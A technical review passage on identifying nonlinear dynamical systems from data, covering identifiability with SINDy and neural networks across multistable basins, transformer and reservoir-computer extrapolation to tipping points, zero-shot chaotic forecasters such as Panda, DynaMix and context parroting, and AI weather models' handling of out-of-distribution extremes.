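Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) is a way to find a system's equations without a neural network. The user lists candidate terms, such as 1, x, x² and x³. The method estimates the rate of change at each measured state and finds the weighted sum of terms that best fits those rates. It then drops the terms with very small weights and fits the rest again.

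Göring and colleagues prove that if the list of candidate terms contains every term in the true rule, one trajectory from one basin determines the rule in every basin. This does not hold if all the states on the trajectory satisfy some equation built from the listed terms.

Suppose a bead in the double well passes through 2, 1.5 and 0.5 on various runs and rests at 1, with rates of −6, −1.875, 0.375 and 0. The only cubic polynomial that passes through these four points is x − x³, which implies a valley at −1, although no bead has ever been there. If the bead had always rested at 1, the data would establish only that the cubic's four weights add up to zero, because the terms 1, x, x² and x³ all equal 1 at that state.

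A moving trajectory can also fail to identify the system that produced it. The frictionless oscillator x' = y, y' = −x can travel round the circle x² + y² = 1. Adding any nonzero multiple of x² + y² − 1 to either equation leaves the rates on that circle unchanged but alters them elsewhere, so data from the circle cannot distinguish the resulting systems. No single trajectory of this oscillator is enough to identify it. Two circles of different sizes are enough if the candidate equations contain only terms up to cubic, because the only polynomial of degree three or less that vanishes on both circles is zero.

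The theorem fails if the list lacks a term. Without x³, the best fit to the four measurements above is

−3.75x² + 5.175x − 1.3125,

which is never off by more than 0.12 on the data. At x = −1 it gives −10.2 instead of 0, so beads on the left run off towards minus infinity. A very long list is no cure either, since many combinations of terms may then fit equally well. Göring and colleagues expect that for systems such as the brain or the climate, people usually won't know the right terms.

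Boullé, Halikias and colleagues (2026), in *One-shot identification of analytic systems*, extend the result to experiments in which someone chooses the input. Given a correct list of analytic terms (functions that have a power series around every point, such as polynomials, sines and exponentials), one complete, noise-free experiment identifies the weights for almost every input or for none. In the double well, only the starts −1, 0 and 1 fail, and a randomly chosen start is almost certain to avoid them. The oscillator gives a good reason to disturb a system instead of just watching it. When it is left to itself, every start fails, but a push that moves it from one circle to another would identify the weights, so almost any random push would too.

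A 2022 result established that one trajectory is enough to identify almost every linear system. But Casolo, Becker and Kilbertus (2025), in *Identifiability Challenges in Sparse Linear Ordinary Differential Equations*, found that one trajectory may not be enough for sparse systems, in which each variable depends on only a few others. Sparse systems are a negligible fraction of all linear systems, but they are common in science. When one trajectory is not enough, the wrong system can fit the observations well. For example, suppose two quantities decay independently at the same rate, x' = −x and y' = −y, starting from x = 1 and y = 2. Since y is always twice x, the rule x' = −x + (y − 2x) fits just as well.

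### Changing the rule where there are no data

With a universal family the situation is much worse. Göring and colleagues prove that infinitely many vector fields match a multistable system exactly on the observed basins and are wrong elsewhere. (They assume that trajectories in the unobserved part don't wander through all of it.)

The proof changes the true rule only inside a small patch of an unobserved basin, away from the attractor. The replacement rule there has an attracting resting state. A smooth function that equals 1 in the middle of the patch and 0 outside it blends the two rules. The rule stays the same throughout the observed basins, so no data from them can reveal the change.

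In the double well, the patch could run from −0.6 to −0.4, with the new attractor at −0.5. Beads that start between −0.5 and 0 would then stop at −0.5 instead of rolling to −1 as they should. The patch could go almost anywhere on the left, so there are infinitely many wrong rules. A universal family can approximate each of them as closely as it can approximate the right one.

However, strict learnability is a very high standard, because one bad model in the family violates it, no matter how unlikely training is to find that model. By the same standard, no universal family could learn to label photographs either. It is more useful to ask what share of the weight settings that fit the data also get the other basins right. Göring and colleagues define this share formally, but their theorem doesn't determine its size, which could be close to 1 or close to 0.

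### One basin of the Duffing oscillator

To see what training finds in practice, Göring and colleagues used the Duffing oscillator, which is a double well for a bead with momentum:

x' = y, y' = −0.5y + x − 0.1x³.

Here x is the position, y is the speed and −0.5y is friction. The bead comes to rest at about x = −3.16 or x = 3.16.

In one study of a system with two basins, researchers took four trajectories from one basin and trained a reservoir computer, a neural ODE and a piecewise-linear recurrent network on them, 50 times each. All three methods reproduced the training trajectories but generally failed in the other basin. The same methods learned both basins when trained on data from both, so the networks could represent the whole system.

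The recurrent network's overall error stayed high when the researchers added more measurements from one basin, but fell quickly when the measurements came from both basins. They found the same failure in a system with two chaotic attractors, where many of the neural ODEs' trajectories also diverged to infinity. SINDy, given the right quadratic terms, recovered both attractors from a trajectory on only one of them.

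These failures matter for the view that data and scale can make up for differences between designs, because more data would help here only if it came from other regions of the state space. The field may have been slow to notice the problem because its usual tests don't expose it. Göring and colleagues surveyed 59 papers and counted only three uses of explicitly multistable systems.

### Why training settles on one attractor

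The starting weights are part of the cause. Göring and colleagues drew recurrent networks at random, ran each from many states and recorded where the trajectories ended up. With the small weights that people normally start from, every network had a single resting state. Larger weights produced more attractors, but gradient descent could then hardly train the networks. The preference for simple functions helped Mingard and colleagues' networks with yes-or-no inputs, but it makes multistable systems harder to learn if "simple" means having one attractor.

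A retraining test showed that the starting weights can't be the whole explanation. The researchers took 20 networks that already reproduced both valleys and retrained each one 20 times on data from one valley. The error in that valley barely changed, while the error in the other rose about twentyfold, so training led the networks away from a good solution.

To find out why, they examined how the loss changes when the weights move slightly in each of about 500 independent directions:

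| Data used for the loss | Directions that curve up | Flat directions | Directions that curve down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both basins | 172 | 182 | 150 |
| One basin | 103 | 311 | 90 |

In both cases the good solutions are saddle points, since the loss curves down in some directions. The downward curvature is at most about 0.002, while the steepest upward curvature is over 200. But with data from one basin, far fewer directions constrain the weights, so they can drift a long way during training, and the loss does not rise when the other valley disappears.

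Göring and colleagues also found that the good solutions are sharp, meaning that the loss rises quickly as the weights move away from them. Gradient descent tends to settle in wide minima, which in most of deep learning are associated with better performance on new cases. But the networks that had learned both valleys were in narrower minima than those that had learned one. This is a correlation, and it may only reflect that a network has less slack when it has to represent two valleys.

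Saddle points and drift do not explain why the reservoir computers failed, because these computers are trained by a least-squares calculation with an exact solution.

### A reservoir computer that found the other valley

Reservoir computers don't always fail, either. *Learning Beyond Experience* tested them on the same oscillator with the same constants. A reservoir with only 75 units, trained on ten trajectories from one basin, located the unseen attractor and predicted the correct valley for 35 of 36 sample trajectories. It was about as accurate as reservoirs trained on both basins, provided that the training trajectories started from a wide enough range of positions and speeds (up to about 7 or more in each). When the range was only 4, the reservoir produced a false attractor near x = 1.1.

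These researchers added noise to the data and penalised large output weights, which is a soft preference of the kind Wilson recommends, whereas Göring and colleagues used plain least squares. Nobody seems to have checked how much of the disagreement this difference in training explains.

The range of starts probably matters more than it first appears, because this bead has momentum. Released at x = 10, it has far more energy than it needs to cross the hill, so it swings through both valleys several times before friction traps it in one. A trajectory that ends on the left may therefore have passed around the attractor on the right, so the data contain information about that region even though no trajectory settles there. In the original double well, a bead never crosses the hill, so the data would contain no such information.

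A harder test used a pendulum swinging over three magnets, whose basins of attraction are finely interleaved. A reservoir with 2,500 units, trained on 100 trajectories that all ended at the same magnet, predicted the correct magnet in 67 percent of cases. Guessing the magnet nearest to the last measured position was correct in 47 percent.

So a general model can sometimes find an unobserved basin. But these results are only weak evidence that it can extrapolate into a region no trajectory has visited, and the reservoirs' accuracy dropped for starting points well outside the training range.

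### What one trajectory can determine

In *When is a System Discoverable from Data?*, Shumaylov, Zaika and colleagues (2025) asked which systems a single trajectory determines uniquely. If the system could follow any continuous rule, the trajectory must come arbitrarily close to every state in the region to determine it. No multistable system meets this condition, in agreement with Göring and colleagues.

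Much less data is needed if the rule must be analytic, because two analytic functions that agree on a short interval agree everywhere. The only analytic rule that exactly fits a bead moving anywhere on the right is x − x³. The rule that equals x − x³ above 0 and x − 4x³ below it also fits, but it is not analytic. With three state variables, two different analytic rules can agree on a surface, which has dimension 2, but not on a set of higher dimension. The Lorenz attractor has a dimension of about 2.06, so one trajectory on it is enough to single out the Lorenz equations among analytic rules.

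A single trajectory does not by itself determine the rule of a system with a conserved quantity. If energy keeps the value E along the trajectory, adding any multiple of (energy − E) to the rule leaves the fit unchanged. Knowing the conservation law beforehand can restore uniqueness, because it excludes most of the alternatives. The paper's subtitle, "Discovery Requires Chaos", is too strong, since the double well is not chaotic. The paper acknowledges that chaos is not necessary in every class of functions.

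Many neural networks are analytic, including those with sigmoid activations, so this might seem to answer Göring and colleagues. The trouble is that uniqueness depends on exact data. Consider the rule

x' = x − x³ + 0.001·e^(−10x).

This rule is analytic, and for x above 0 it stays within 0.001 of the true rule, but its left-hand valley is at about −0.6 instead of −1. More accurate measurements would rule it out, but a rule with a smaller constant and a steeper exponential could fit those measurements and still be wrong on the left. For any positive measurement error, some analytic rules fit the data for x above 0 but fail for x below 0.

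Shumaylov and colleagues prove that noisy data from suitable chaotic systems give nearly the right rule if the class of candidate rules has a fixed, finite number of weights, as SINDy's list of candidate terms does. For infinite-dimensional classes, they need a penalty that favours some solutions over others, which is an inductive bias.

### Exploding gradients

Chaotic data are informative, but they make gradient descent difficult. Each weight is adjusted according to how a small change in it would affect the loss, often many steps later. Under the chaotic rule 4x(1 − x), small differences roughly double at each step, so that effect grows by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in 50 steps. A gradient that large is useless because it predicts the loss correctly only for tiny changes in the weight.

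Mikhaeil, Monfared and Durstewitz (2021), in *On the difficulty of learning chaotic dynamics with RNNs*, showed that exploding gradients are unavoidable for recurrent networks that produce chaos. Making the network forget old disturbances can keep gradients small, but then it can't be chaotic.

One remedy is sparse teacher forcing, which resets the network's state to match the data at regular intervals during training. Göring and colleagues did this every 15 steps. With the rule above, a reset every 5 steps would limit the growth to about 32-fold. If the resets are too frequent, though, the network isn't trained to run on its own.

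Hess and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, replaced the occasional resets with a gentle correction at every step:

corrected state = (1 − α)·(network's state) + α·(state inferred from the data).

During training, the correction multiplies the growth of the gradients at each step by 1 − α. For a rule that doubles small differences, α = ½ is enough to stop the gradients from growing on average. After training, the network runs without the correction.

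Methods of this kind work very well on chaotic systems with one attractor, even with short recordings. They don't help a network learn a basin that is missing from the training data, because there are no data there to pull the network towards. The recurrent networks that missed the second valley had used teacher forcing.

### Building in part of the answer

Data from every basin would solve the problem, but collecting them may be impossible, or dangerous if it means pushing a system such as the climate into another basin. The alternative is to build knowledge into the model, and this knowledge can be less complete than a full list of terms.

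A model can combine known equations with neural networks that stand in for the unknown parts. *Functional and parametric identifiability for universal differential equations* (2025) tests such models on a simulated biological circuit in which one function activates a process and another represses it. The paper compares versions where a flexible approximator replaces neither function, one of them or both. The data determined the circuit's decay rate well in every version. They determined the replaced functions less tightly, but the uncertainty did not necessarily accumulate as approximators replaced more of the known terms.

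Another option is to guarantee a property of the solution, such as a stable resting state, which ordinary training doesn't ensure even when the system that produced the data has one. Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, train a vector field together with an energy-like function that must decrease along every trajectory in the basin. A final layer corrects the vector field wherever it would break this condition. The network then always has a stable state at a known location, and its basin is exactly the region where the energy-like function is below 1. They prove that such networks can approximate every sufficiently smooth system with a stable state of this kind on its basin. The guarantee covers only the network's own basin, so the network must still learn the true boundary from data, and other attractors need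 separate treatment.

Training on many related systems can also supply missing information. These models share most of their weights across all the systems and give each system a few numbers of its own, called features. After training, the features often line up with a real control parameter, such as the constant push c in the double well. Turning the feature up beyond its training range was usually not enough to predict the loss of the left-hand valley, and the models needed new data from the other side of the tipping point.

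Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, traced this failure to a mismatch between the models and typical physical systems. Changing c shifts the whole vector field up or down without changing its slopes. In the usual models, a single feature changes both shifts and slopes and acts on many weights at once. Slight errors in the slopes then grow in proportion to the distance from the training range and can make the model predict tipping points that the system doesn't have. They therefore used separate features for shifts and slopes, and penalised features that influence many weights.

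Networks that advance in steps can also extrapolate poorly to new parameter values. The solution of x' = −px shrinks by a factor of e^(−p) in each unit of time, which is not linear in p, so a model whose weights depend linearly on p is accurate only near the values it was trained on. Trede and colleagues derive a limit on how far such a model can reliably extrapolate.

With these changes, the models predicted behaviour beyond tipping points without any data from there. The method assumes that the control parameter enters the equations linearly, or does so after a simple change of variable, and that it affects only a few mechanisms. This is true of the Lorenz system and of many standard models in ecology and epidemiology. If the assumption is false for another system, data from one side of the tipping point may not be enough to detect this.

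## Whether equally general architectures reach equally far

If generality explains the reach of neural networks, two universal architectures that learn a task equally well should also do about equally well outside their training data. Transformers and reservoir computers are useful to compare because both families have universality theorems, but a transformer computes its next output from a list of recent inputs, while a reservoir computer keeps a running internal state.

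### Predicting a collapse

Zhai and colleagues made this comparison on their simulated food chain, whose populations collapse once the carrying capacity K passes a threshold just below 1. Both networks received the three populations and the value of K as inputs, and learned to predict one step ahead at K = 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99. Running on their own at those values, both could follow the true populations for four to five Lyapunov times. At K = 1.0, the reservoir computer's populations fluctuated for a while and then collapsed, as the true ones do, but the transformer's kept fluctuating.

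The researchers then tested three other systems: a model of a power grid whose voltage collapses when the load gets too high, the Ikeda map (a model of a laser pulse in an optical cavity), and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, in which chaos gives way to a regular travelling wave. For each system, they trained 50 networks of each design and started each network from 20 different stretches of data. They then raised the parameter step by step and recorded whether the simulated system collapsed and, if so, at what value.

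| System | True threshold | Transformer runs that collapsed | Their average threshold | Reservoir runs that collapsed | Their average threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food chain | 0.99976 | 38% | 1.150 | 100% | 0.99986 |
| Power grid | 2.98983 | 0.1% | 3.026 | 100% | 2.98983 |
| Ikeda map | 1.0027 | 0% | none | 100% | 1.0073 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 200.04 | 30% | 200.33 | 94% | 200.16 |

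The 38 percent flatters the transformers. Zhai and colleagues counted a collapse anywhere in the range they searched, and they searched a wider range for transformers. The average threshold of 1.15 is about 16 times as far beyond the highest training value as the true threshold is. (Their text says that transformers "never predicted a single collapse", which fits the runs at K = 1.0 but not their own statistics.)

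Three training values are very few for a transformer, so the researchers tried 27 for the food chain, 21 for the power grid and 31 for the Ikeda map. They also varied the transformers' size from 670,000 to 15 million weights. Neither change had much effect. This counts against the idea that more data can make up for a difference in design, although all the extra data came from the safe side of the threshold.

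The comparison is confounded, though, because the transformers were harder to train. On the food chain, their error at the training values was 0.026, against 0.002 for the reservoir computers, even though they had about a million data points and the reservoir computers had at most 10,000. Training took over 5,000 seconds for a transformer and less than three for a reservoir computer. A defender of generality can fairly reply that the transformers had not learned the system well enough in the first place.

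The set-up may also have favoured the reservoir computers. An automatic search tuned their settings for each system, while the transformers used the same settings for the food chain, the power grid and the Ikeda map. Grebogi and Lai have also been developing reservoir computers for this task since 2021, and a team that specialises in transformers might get better results from them. So the experiment is good evidence that an ordinary transformer, trained in the ordinary way, extrapolates badly here, but much weaker evidence about what transformers could do with a different training method.

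Zhai and colleagues suggest a heuristic explanation for the gap. In a reservoir computer, K acts as a constant push on the network's state at every step. As K changes, the network's own dynamics gradually deform, and an attractor can disappear. A transformer may instead learn rules for continuing recent patterns, with K mildly adjusting the patterns' size or speed.

Part of this explanation is doubtful, because a transformer that takes its own outputs as its next inputs is also a dynamical system, whose state is the list of its last few hundred values. It can lose an attractor too, as some of the transformers did. The difference therefore seems to lie in which solutions training tends to find, as the rival view, a match between networks and the world, would predict. But a reservoir computer's bias does not suit every problem. In one experiment mentioned earlier, reservoir computers generally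 missed the second valley of the Duffing oscillator when all their data came from the first.

### One model for thousands of systems

Zhai and colleagues trained new networks for each system. In zero-shot forecasting, a single trained model must instead infer everything specific to a new system from a short stretch of data, called the context.

To get enough training systems, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025), in *Panda*, combined 129 published chaotic systems in pairs, randomly altering the constants of both and letting one drive the other. They kept the roughly 20,000 combinations that passed several tests for chaos and trained a transformer with 21 million weights on their simulated trajectories. For testing, they set aside 20 of the original systems and derived 9,300 systems from them, none built from the same originals as the training systems.

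Panda forecast these more accurately than general time-series models of up to 200 million weights. It also outperformed Chronos, a transformer for time series, on recordings of a double pendulum, electronic circuits and crawling worms, even after Chronos was given extra training on the same chaotic systems. Panda was trained only on systems with three variables, yet it could forecast the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation and the flow of a fluid past a cylinder. It outperformed two specialised networks trained on the context alone.

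Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ChaosNexus*, trained another transformer on the same 20,000 systems. Their model processes the data at several time scales, and its loss penalises a wrong distribution of states as well as errors at individual points. Its short-term accuracy was similar to Panda's, and its long-run statistics were better. It also forecast temperatures at weather stations for the next five days with an average error below 1°C, although it had trained on no weather data and was given only 512 hours of each station's records. Networks trained on up to 473,000 samples of station data were off by at least 3°C. This result is surprising and needs independent confirmation.

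A very small model can compete with these transformers. *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (Hemmer and Durstewitz, 2025) introduced DynaMix, which has about 10,000 weights and was trained on only 34 systems. It combines several small, almost linear recurrent networks. At each step, a selector compares the present state with the context and sets how much each network contributes to the next state. On 54 test systems, DynaMix reproduced the long-run statistics better than Panda, Chronos and several other large models, even though Panda's training data included variants of the test systems. It also matched the best of these models in forecasts ten steps ahead.

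Lai and colleagues also tested DynaMix and found Panda more accurate. This doesn't really conflict with Hemmer and Durstewitz's result, because each team's model did best at what the team had designed it for. Lai and colleagues designed Panda for accurate forecasts over a limited horizon, while Hemmer and Durstewitz let each model run for 10,000 steps and compared its attractor with the true one.

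### Forecasting by copying

Some of this zero-shot success may have a much simpler explanation. Chronos often forecasts a chaotic system by finding an earlier stretch of the context that resembles the latest data and repeating what came next. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, turned this habit into an algorithm with no trained weights at all:

1. Take the last few values of the context, for example the last five.
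2. Find the five consecutive values earlier in the context that are closest to them.
3. Copy whatever followed those values, and use it as the forecast.
4. If the copy reaches the end of the context, repeat it.

They tested the algorithm on 135 chaotic systems, with 512 data points as context. It beat Chronos, DynaMix and four other pretrained models, not including Panda, in point-by-point accuracy and in reproducing the shape of the attractor. It also needed about a million times less computation than Chronos. On measurements from 28 coupled electronic circuits, its average error over 50 steps was 0.083, against 0.111 for the best pretrained model. By the same measure, it did best on heart recordings, but two of the large models were slightly better on a turbulent flow.

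Transformers may learn to copy as a side effect of learning language. Many develop induction heads, parts of the attention mechanism that look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. This is useful in text, where names and phrases recur, and it can also continue a repeating wave. Zhang and Gilpin suggest that this is why language models can often forecast time series without further training.

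If so, some of the apparent reach of these models is retrieval from the input. The context contains the new system's behaviour, and the model only has to find the right piece of it, as context parroting does.

Lookup tables generally improve too slowly with data to be useful, but chaotic systems with three variables are an easy case for them. Zhang and Gilpin show that the error of the first forecast step should fall like L^(−1/d), where L is the length of the context and d is the dimension of the attractor. For the Lorenz attractor, with d ≈ 2.05, halving the error takes about four times as much context. For an attractor of dimension 10 it takes about a thousand times as much. (Systems with many variables can still have attractors of low dimension, so copying sometimes works on them too.)

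### A forecaster with one adjustable number

Hemmer and Durstewitz, now with Florian Plaswig, reached a similar rule from the opposite direction, by taking DynaMix apart. In *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems* (2026), they replaced its nonlinear parts with linear ones, one after another, and found that performance did not suffer. In the end they had a model called DynaBase, with two adjustable numbers. Requiring the model to reproduce the context exactly whenever it is on the recorded trajectory leaves only one, α:

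next state = successor of the nearest past state + α × (present state − nearest past state).

Suppose the context records a bead's position in the double well every 0.1 units of time as it rolls from 0.5 towards the right-hand valley. The first three entries are 0.500, 0.538 and 0.576. The model then starts at 0.52, which is not in the record. The nearest recorded state is 0.500, and its successor is 0.538. The starting point is 0.02 above the nearest state, so with α = 1.006 the rule adds 0.0201 to the successor. The result is 0.558, which matches the true position to three decimals.

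With α = 0, the rule ignores the gap and returns 0.538. Hemmer and colleagues prove that this case is the same as context parroting if each "state" consists of the last few measurements. With α = 1, the model copies the recorded motion instead of the recorded position, so it runs alongside the old trajectory at a constant distance.

When α is slightly above 1, the model moves away from the old trajectory, as neighbouring trajectories do in a chaotic system. At α = 1.006 the gap doubles in about 116 steps, unless a different past state becomes the nearest one first. Switching to a new nearest state can keep the trajectory within bounds, in which case it is chaotic. Pure copying can never produce chaos, because it ends up repeating one stretch of the record forever.

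The double well also shows where the rule fails. If the model has the same record but starts at −0.5, the nearest past state is still 0.500, from which the recorded bead moved 0.038 to the right. With α = 1, the model therefore moves its bead right to −0.462, whereas a real bead would roll left to −0.538. After 14 steps the model's bead has crossed the hill, and it later settles in the wrong valley. The rule works on a wide range of systems, but it cannot find a basin that is missing from the context, which is the problem the learnability theorems describe.

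The results below are for the same 54 chaotic systems, with 2,000 data points as context. Lower is better in every column. The power spectrum describes how a signal's variation is spread over fast and slow oscillations.

| Method | Error in attractor shape | Error in power spectrum | Error over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBase, α chosen for long-run behaviour | 1.76 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| DynaBase, weights chosen for next-step accuracy | 4.34 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
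| Copying the nearest state's successor | 5.00 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Straight-line fit to neighbouring states | 2.25 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| DynaMix | 3.83 | 0.17 | 0.35 |

DynaBase also did better overall than Panda and Chronos. The top row uses an α chosen separately for each system, which makes the comparison with zero-shot models a little unfair. Hemmer and colleagues therefore estimated a single value, 1.006, from 30 other systems and used it for all 54. With nothing fitted to the test systems, DynaBase still performed about as well as networks trained on each of them.

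DynaBase has some weaknesses. Adding 10 percent noise to the context raised its error over ten steps from 0.13 to 1.34. On a model of the atmosphere with ten variables, Chronos-2, a newer version of Chronos, had a lower error over ten steps (0.69 against 1.01), though its long-run behaviour was far worse. DynaMix also had a lower short-term error than DynaBase on five of seven real-world series, such as traffic and temperature. Hemmer and colleagues present DynaBase mainly as a tool for understanding larger models and do not claim that it is the best forecaster.

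### What the training rewards

The top two rows of the table use the same formula and data and differ only in the goal of training, yet one version's error in attractor shape is less than half the other's. Choosing the weights for next-step accuracy gave a typical α of 0.96, which pulls the model back onto its context and usually produces a repeating cycle. Choosing α for long-run behaviour gave 1.009 and mostly chaotic models, whose largest Lyapunov exponents closely followed the true ones. On this test, changing DynaBase's training goal made a bigger difference than replacing it with a network of 10,000 weights.

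One possible objection is that Hemmer and colleagues chose α with the same measure of attractor shape that they used for scoring. When they chose it with a different measure of long-run behaviour, the error rose from 1.76 to 2.16, still much lower than 4.34.

Training on squared error, a common loss, can favour a constant forecast over one that behaves like the system. One example is the chaotic rule that turns x into 4x(1 − x). Nobody can predict the state 100 steps ahead from an ordinary measurement, so the forecast with the smallest average squared error is always the long-run average, 0.5. Its error is 0.125, while a forecast that picks a realistic state at random has an error of 0.25.

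This happens to several large models. TimesFM and Time-MoE, which were trained on squared error, soon flatten out. Chronos learned to predict probabilities over a list of rounded values, much as a language model predicts the next token, and its forecasts keep oscillating. Panda flattens more slowly. Over 512 steps, its error in attractor shape was 3.93, compared with 4.72 for a version of Chronos fine-tuned on chaotic systems. The two errors were level by 2,048 steps, and Chronos's was slightly lower by 3,584.

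But the training goal can't explain everything. Zhai and colleagues trained both of their designs to predict one step ahead, and only the reservoir computers predicted the collapses reliably. Panda also got noticeably worse when Lai and colleagues removed the layers that relate a system's variables to one another. In an experiment with electronic circuits, Panda's advantage over Chronos, which treats each variable separately, grew as the coupling between the circuits strengthened. Both transformers belong to very general families, so the details of the design mattered here too.

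### The case for the large models

The best evidence that pretrained transformers do more than copy their context comes from an experiment that varied the number of systems in the training data. Lai and colleagues built eight training sets of equal total size, ranging from about 156 systems with 128 trajectories each to about 20,000 systems with one trajectory each. The error on unseen systems fell steadily as the number of training systems rose. A model that only repeated its context should gain little from training on more systems, though it might learn to choose better stretches to repeat.

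This result also favors the generality view, because greater variety in the training data, rather than greater volume, improved reach beyond the training systems without any change of architecture. This matters because simulated systems are easy to produce.

The large model Chronos also beat context parroting on short contexts, where there may be no good match to copy. Zhang and Gilpin think it did so partly by continuing local trends. Copying also assumes that the system's statistics stay the same, so it is a poor method for data that drift. Zhang and Gilpin recommend copying as a minimum standard that a forecaster should beat, and explicitly do not propose replacing large models with it. They also want tests that copying cannot pass, such as predicting what happens beyond a tipping point.

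The food chain is such a test, because a record made before the collapse contains no collapse for a model to copy. Zhai and colleagues tried Panda and Chronos-2 on it without further training. Panda was accurate for several cycles, both below and above the threshold, but then drifted from the true behaviour and could not reliably detect the collapse. Chronos-2 was less accurate even in the short run.

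Panda is at a disadvantage here because it learned from trajectories of separate systems, with no input showing how a parameter was changing. Zhai and colleagues leave open whether much larger transformers, trained across many parameter values, would succeed. To find out, one could generate thousands of systems as Lai and colleagues did, vary a labelled parameter in each until some collapse, and train a transformer on the results. One could then give it data from only the safe side of a new system's threshold and check whether it predicts the collapse on the other side.

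## What weather forecasting shows

The atmosphere is the largest real dynamical system that neural networks now forecast every day. Several teams have trained quite different architectures on nearly the same weather data, which comes close to the comparison needed to test the generality view.

Most of the training data come from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). To make it, ECMWF ran a physics-based model through past decades and kept correcting it with observations. The result is a complete state of the atmosphere for every hour, including places where nobody measured anything. A typical network learns to predict the state 6 to 24 hours ahead. Forecasters then run the network on its own output, so a ten-day forecast with 6-hour steps takes 40 steps.

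Pangu-Weather, a model from 2023, represents each state of the atmosphere with five quantities at 13 heights and four more at the surface, for about a million points on the globe. That makes about 72 million numbers per state, while the 39 years of training data contain only about 340,000 hourly states. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that forecasting from data alone would take about 10³⁰ years of records. That estimate assumed forecasting by copying, as in context parroting, whereas neural networks can forecast after training on about 40 years of records.

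### Three designs with similar skill

The three best-known early models differ in how they combine information from different places. FourCastNet (2022) uses a Fourier operator, which converts weather maps into waves, adjusts the waves and converts them back. Pangu-Weather is a transformer with about 260 million weights, whose attention links neighbouring blocks of air. GraphCast is a graph network with 37 million weights, which passes information along the short and long connections of a mesh covering the globe.

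FourCastNet forecast the rapid strengthening of Hurricane Michael (2018), but its developers warned that hurricane forecasting needed much more rigorous study. Pangu-Weather was the first of the three to do slightly better than ECMWF's physics model on standard measures. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that its model beat the most accurate operational system on 90 percent of 1,380 targets and produced a ten-day forecast in under a minute.

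Performance varies between the designs. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi, another transformer, on 2020 weather. All three beat ECMWF's physics model on wind speed at nearly all forecast lengths. GraphCast and FuXi usually beat it on temperature near the ground too, but Pangu-Weather did not.

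Newer models, which generate many possible forecasts instead of one, can have similar errors despite different architectures. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared GenCast, a transformer that turns random noise into forecasts, with FourCastNet 3, which uses convolutions on a sphere. GenCast's error over seven variables was about 1 percent lower worldwide and 3 to 5 percent lower around tropical cyclones.

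This similarity supports the view that generality explains neural networks' reach, but the designs all treat the atmosphere as a field on a globe and reuse many of their weights in different places. They need some such structure, because a single layer connecting all 72 million inputs to all 72 million outputs would have about 5 × 10¹⁵ weights. This structure also suits the local, uniform laws of physics that Lin and colleagues described. So the evidence suggests that the choice between waves, attention and a mesh matters little once a design has this structure, but not that any universal approximator would work.

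### Operational forecasts in 2026

ECMWF put its own network, AIFS, into daily operation on 25 February 2025 and added an ensemble version, which produces many forecasts at once, on 1 July. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* (2026) reports that AIFS has medium-range errors 5 to 15 percent lower than the physics model's for most variables. The ensemble's advantage reaches 25 percent for some variables, but ECMWF found it worse for temperature at a pressure of 100 hPa, roughly 16 kilometres up.

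AIFS still depends on the physics model for its starting states. An upgrade to the physics model changed the soil-moisture values that AIFS received, and AIFS began to forecast blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a fault ECMWF (2026) nicknamed "rain pox". For the next upgrade, ECMWF trained AIFS further on data from the new physics model, and ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* reports a clear improvement.

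### Removing the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether a network can forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. A cyclone's central pressure falls as it strengthens, so they removed every training sample with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics. This removed roughly the Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. They trained FourCastNet on the remaining data and, for comparison, on the full data, on data missing a random quarter but keeping the strong cyclones, and on data missing the strong cyclones of either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained five networks from different random starts on each of the five training sets, for a total of 25.

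The test used 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure fell below 970 hPa, roughly Category 5. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the others did. But their forecast pressures barely went below 980 hPa, and when a forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any in the training data, they predicted that it would weaken. Nothing in these forecasts indicated the error. The networks trained without a random quarter of the data did fairly well, so the smaller amount of data was not the cause.

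The reduced data still contained many storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure. These did not help, probably because they get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses.

Networks whose training data lacked strong cyclones from only one ocean basin did much better in that basin. They forecast pressures well below 970 hPa for many of the cyclones, and for three of the 13 in the western Pacific they matched the networks trained on the full data. They had evidently learned something about strong cyclones that carried over between oceans.

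Sun and colleagues tested only FourCastNet because retraining is expensive, but they expect other designs to fail in the same way because those designs learn from the same kind of examples. They also found that even the networks trained on the full data got the balance between wind and pressure wrong within about 200 kilometres of a cyclone's centre. A network can therefore forecast a cyclone's strength fairly well without learning one of the main physical relations that govern the cyclone.

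### Rain in Dubai

A model can appear to extrapolate when it has learned from other regions. In April 2024, about 60 mm of rain fell in 12 hours around Dubai, where rainfall in the training data never exceeded 33 mm. GraphCast and AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found many storms of the same type as Dubai's, with comparable or heavier rain, elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere. They then trained GraphCast further on data that capped the rain in those storms at 30 mm but left the Dubai records unchanged. Its rain forecast for Dubai dropped to slightly above 30 mm, though its winds and pressures were still right. GraphCast had therefore learned to forecast Dubai's heavy rain mainly from storms in other places.

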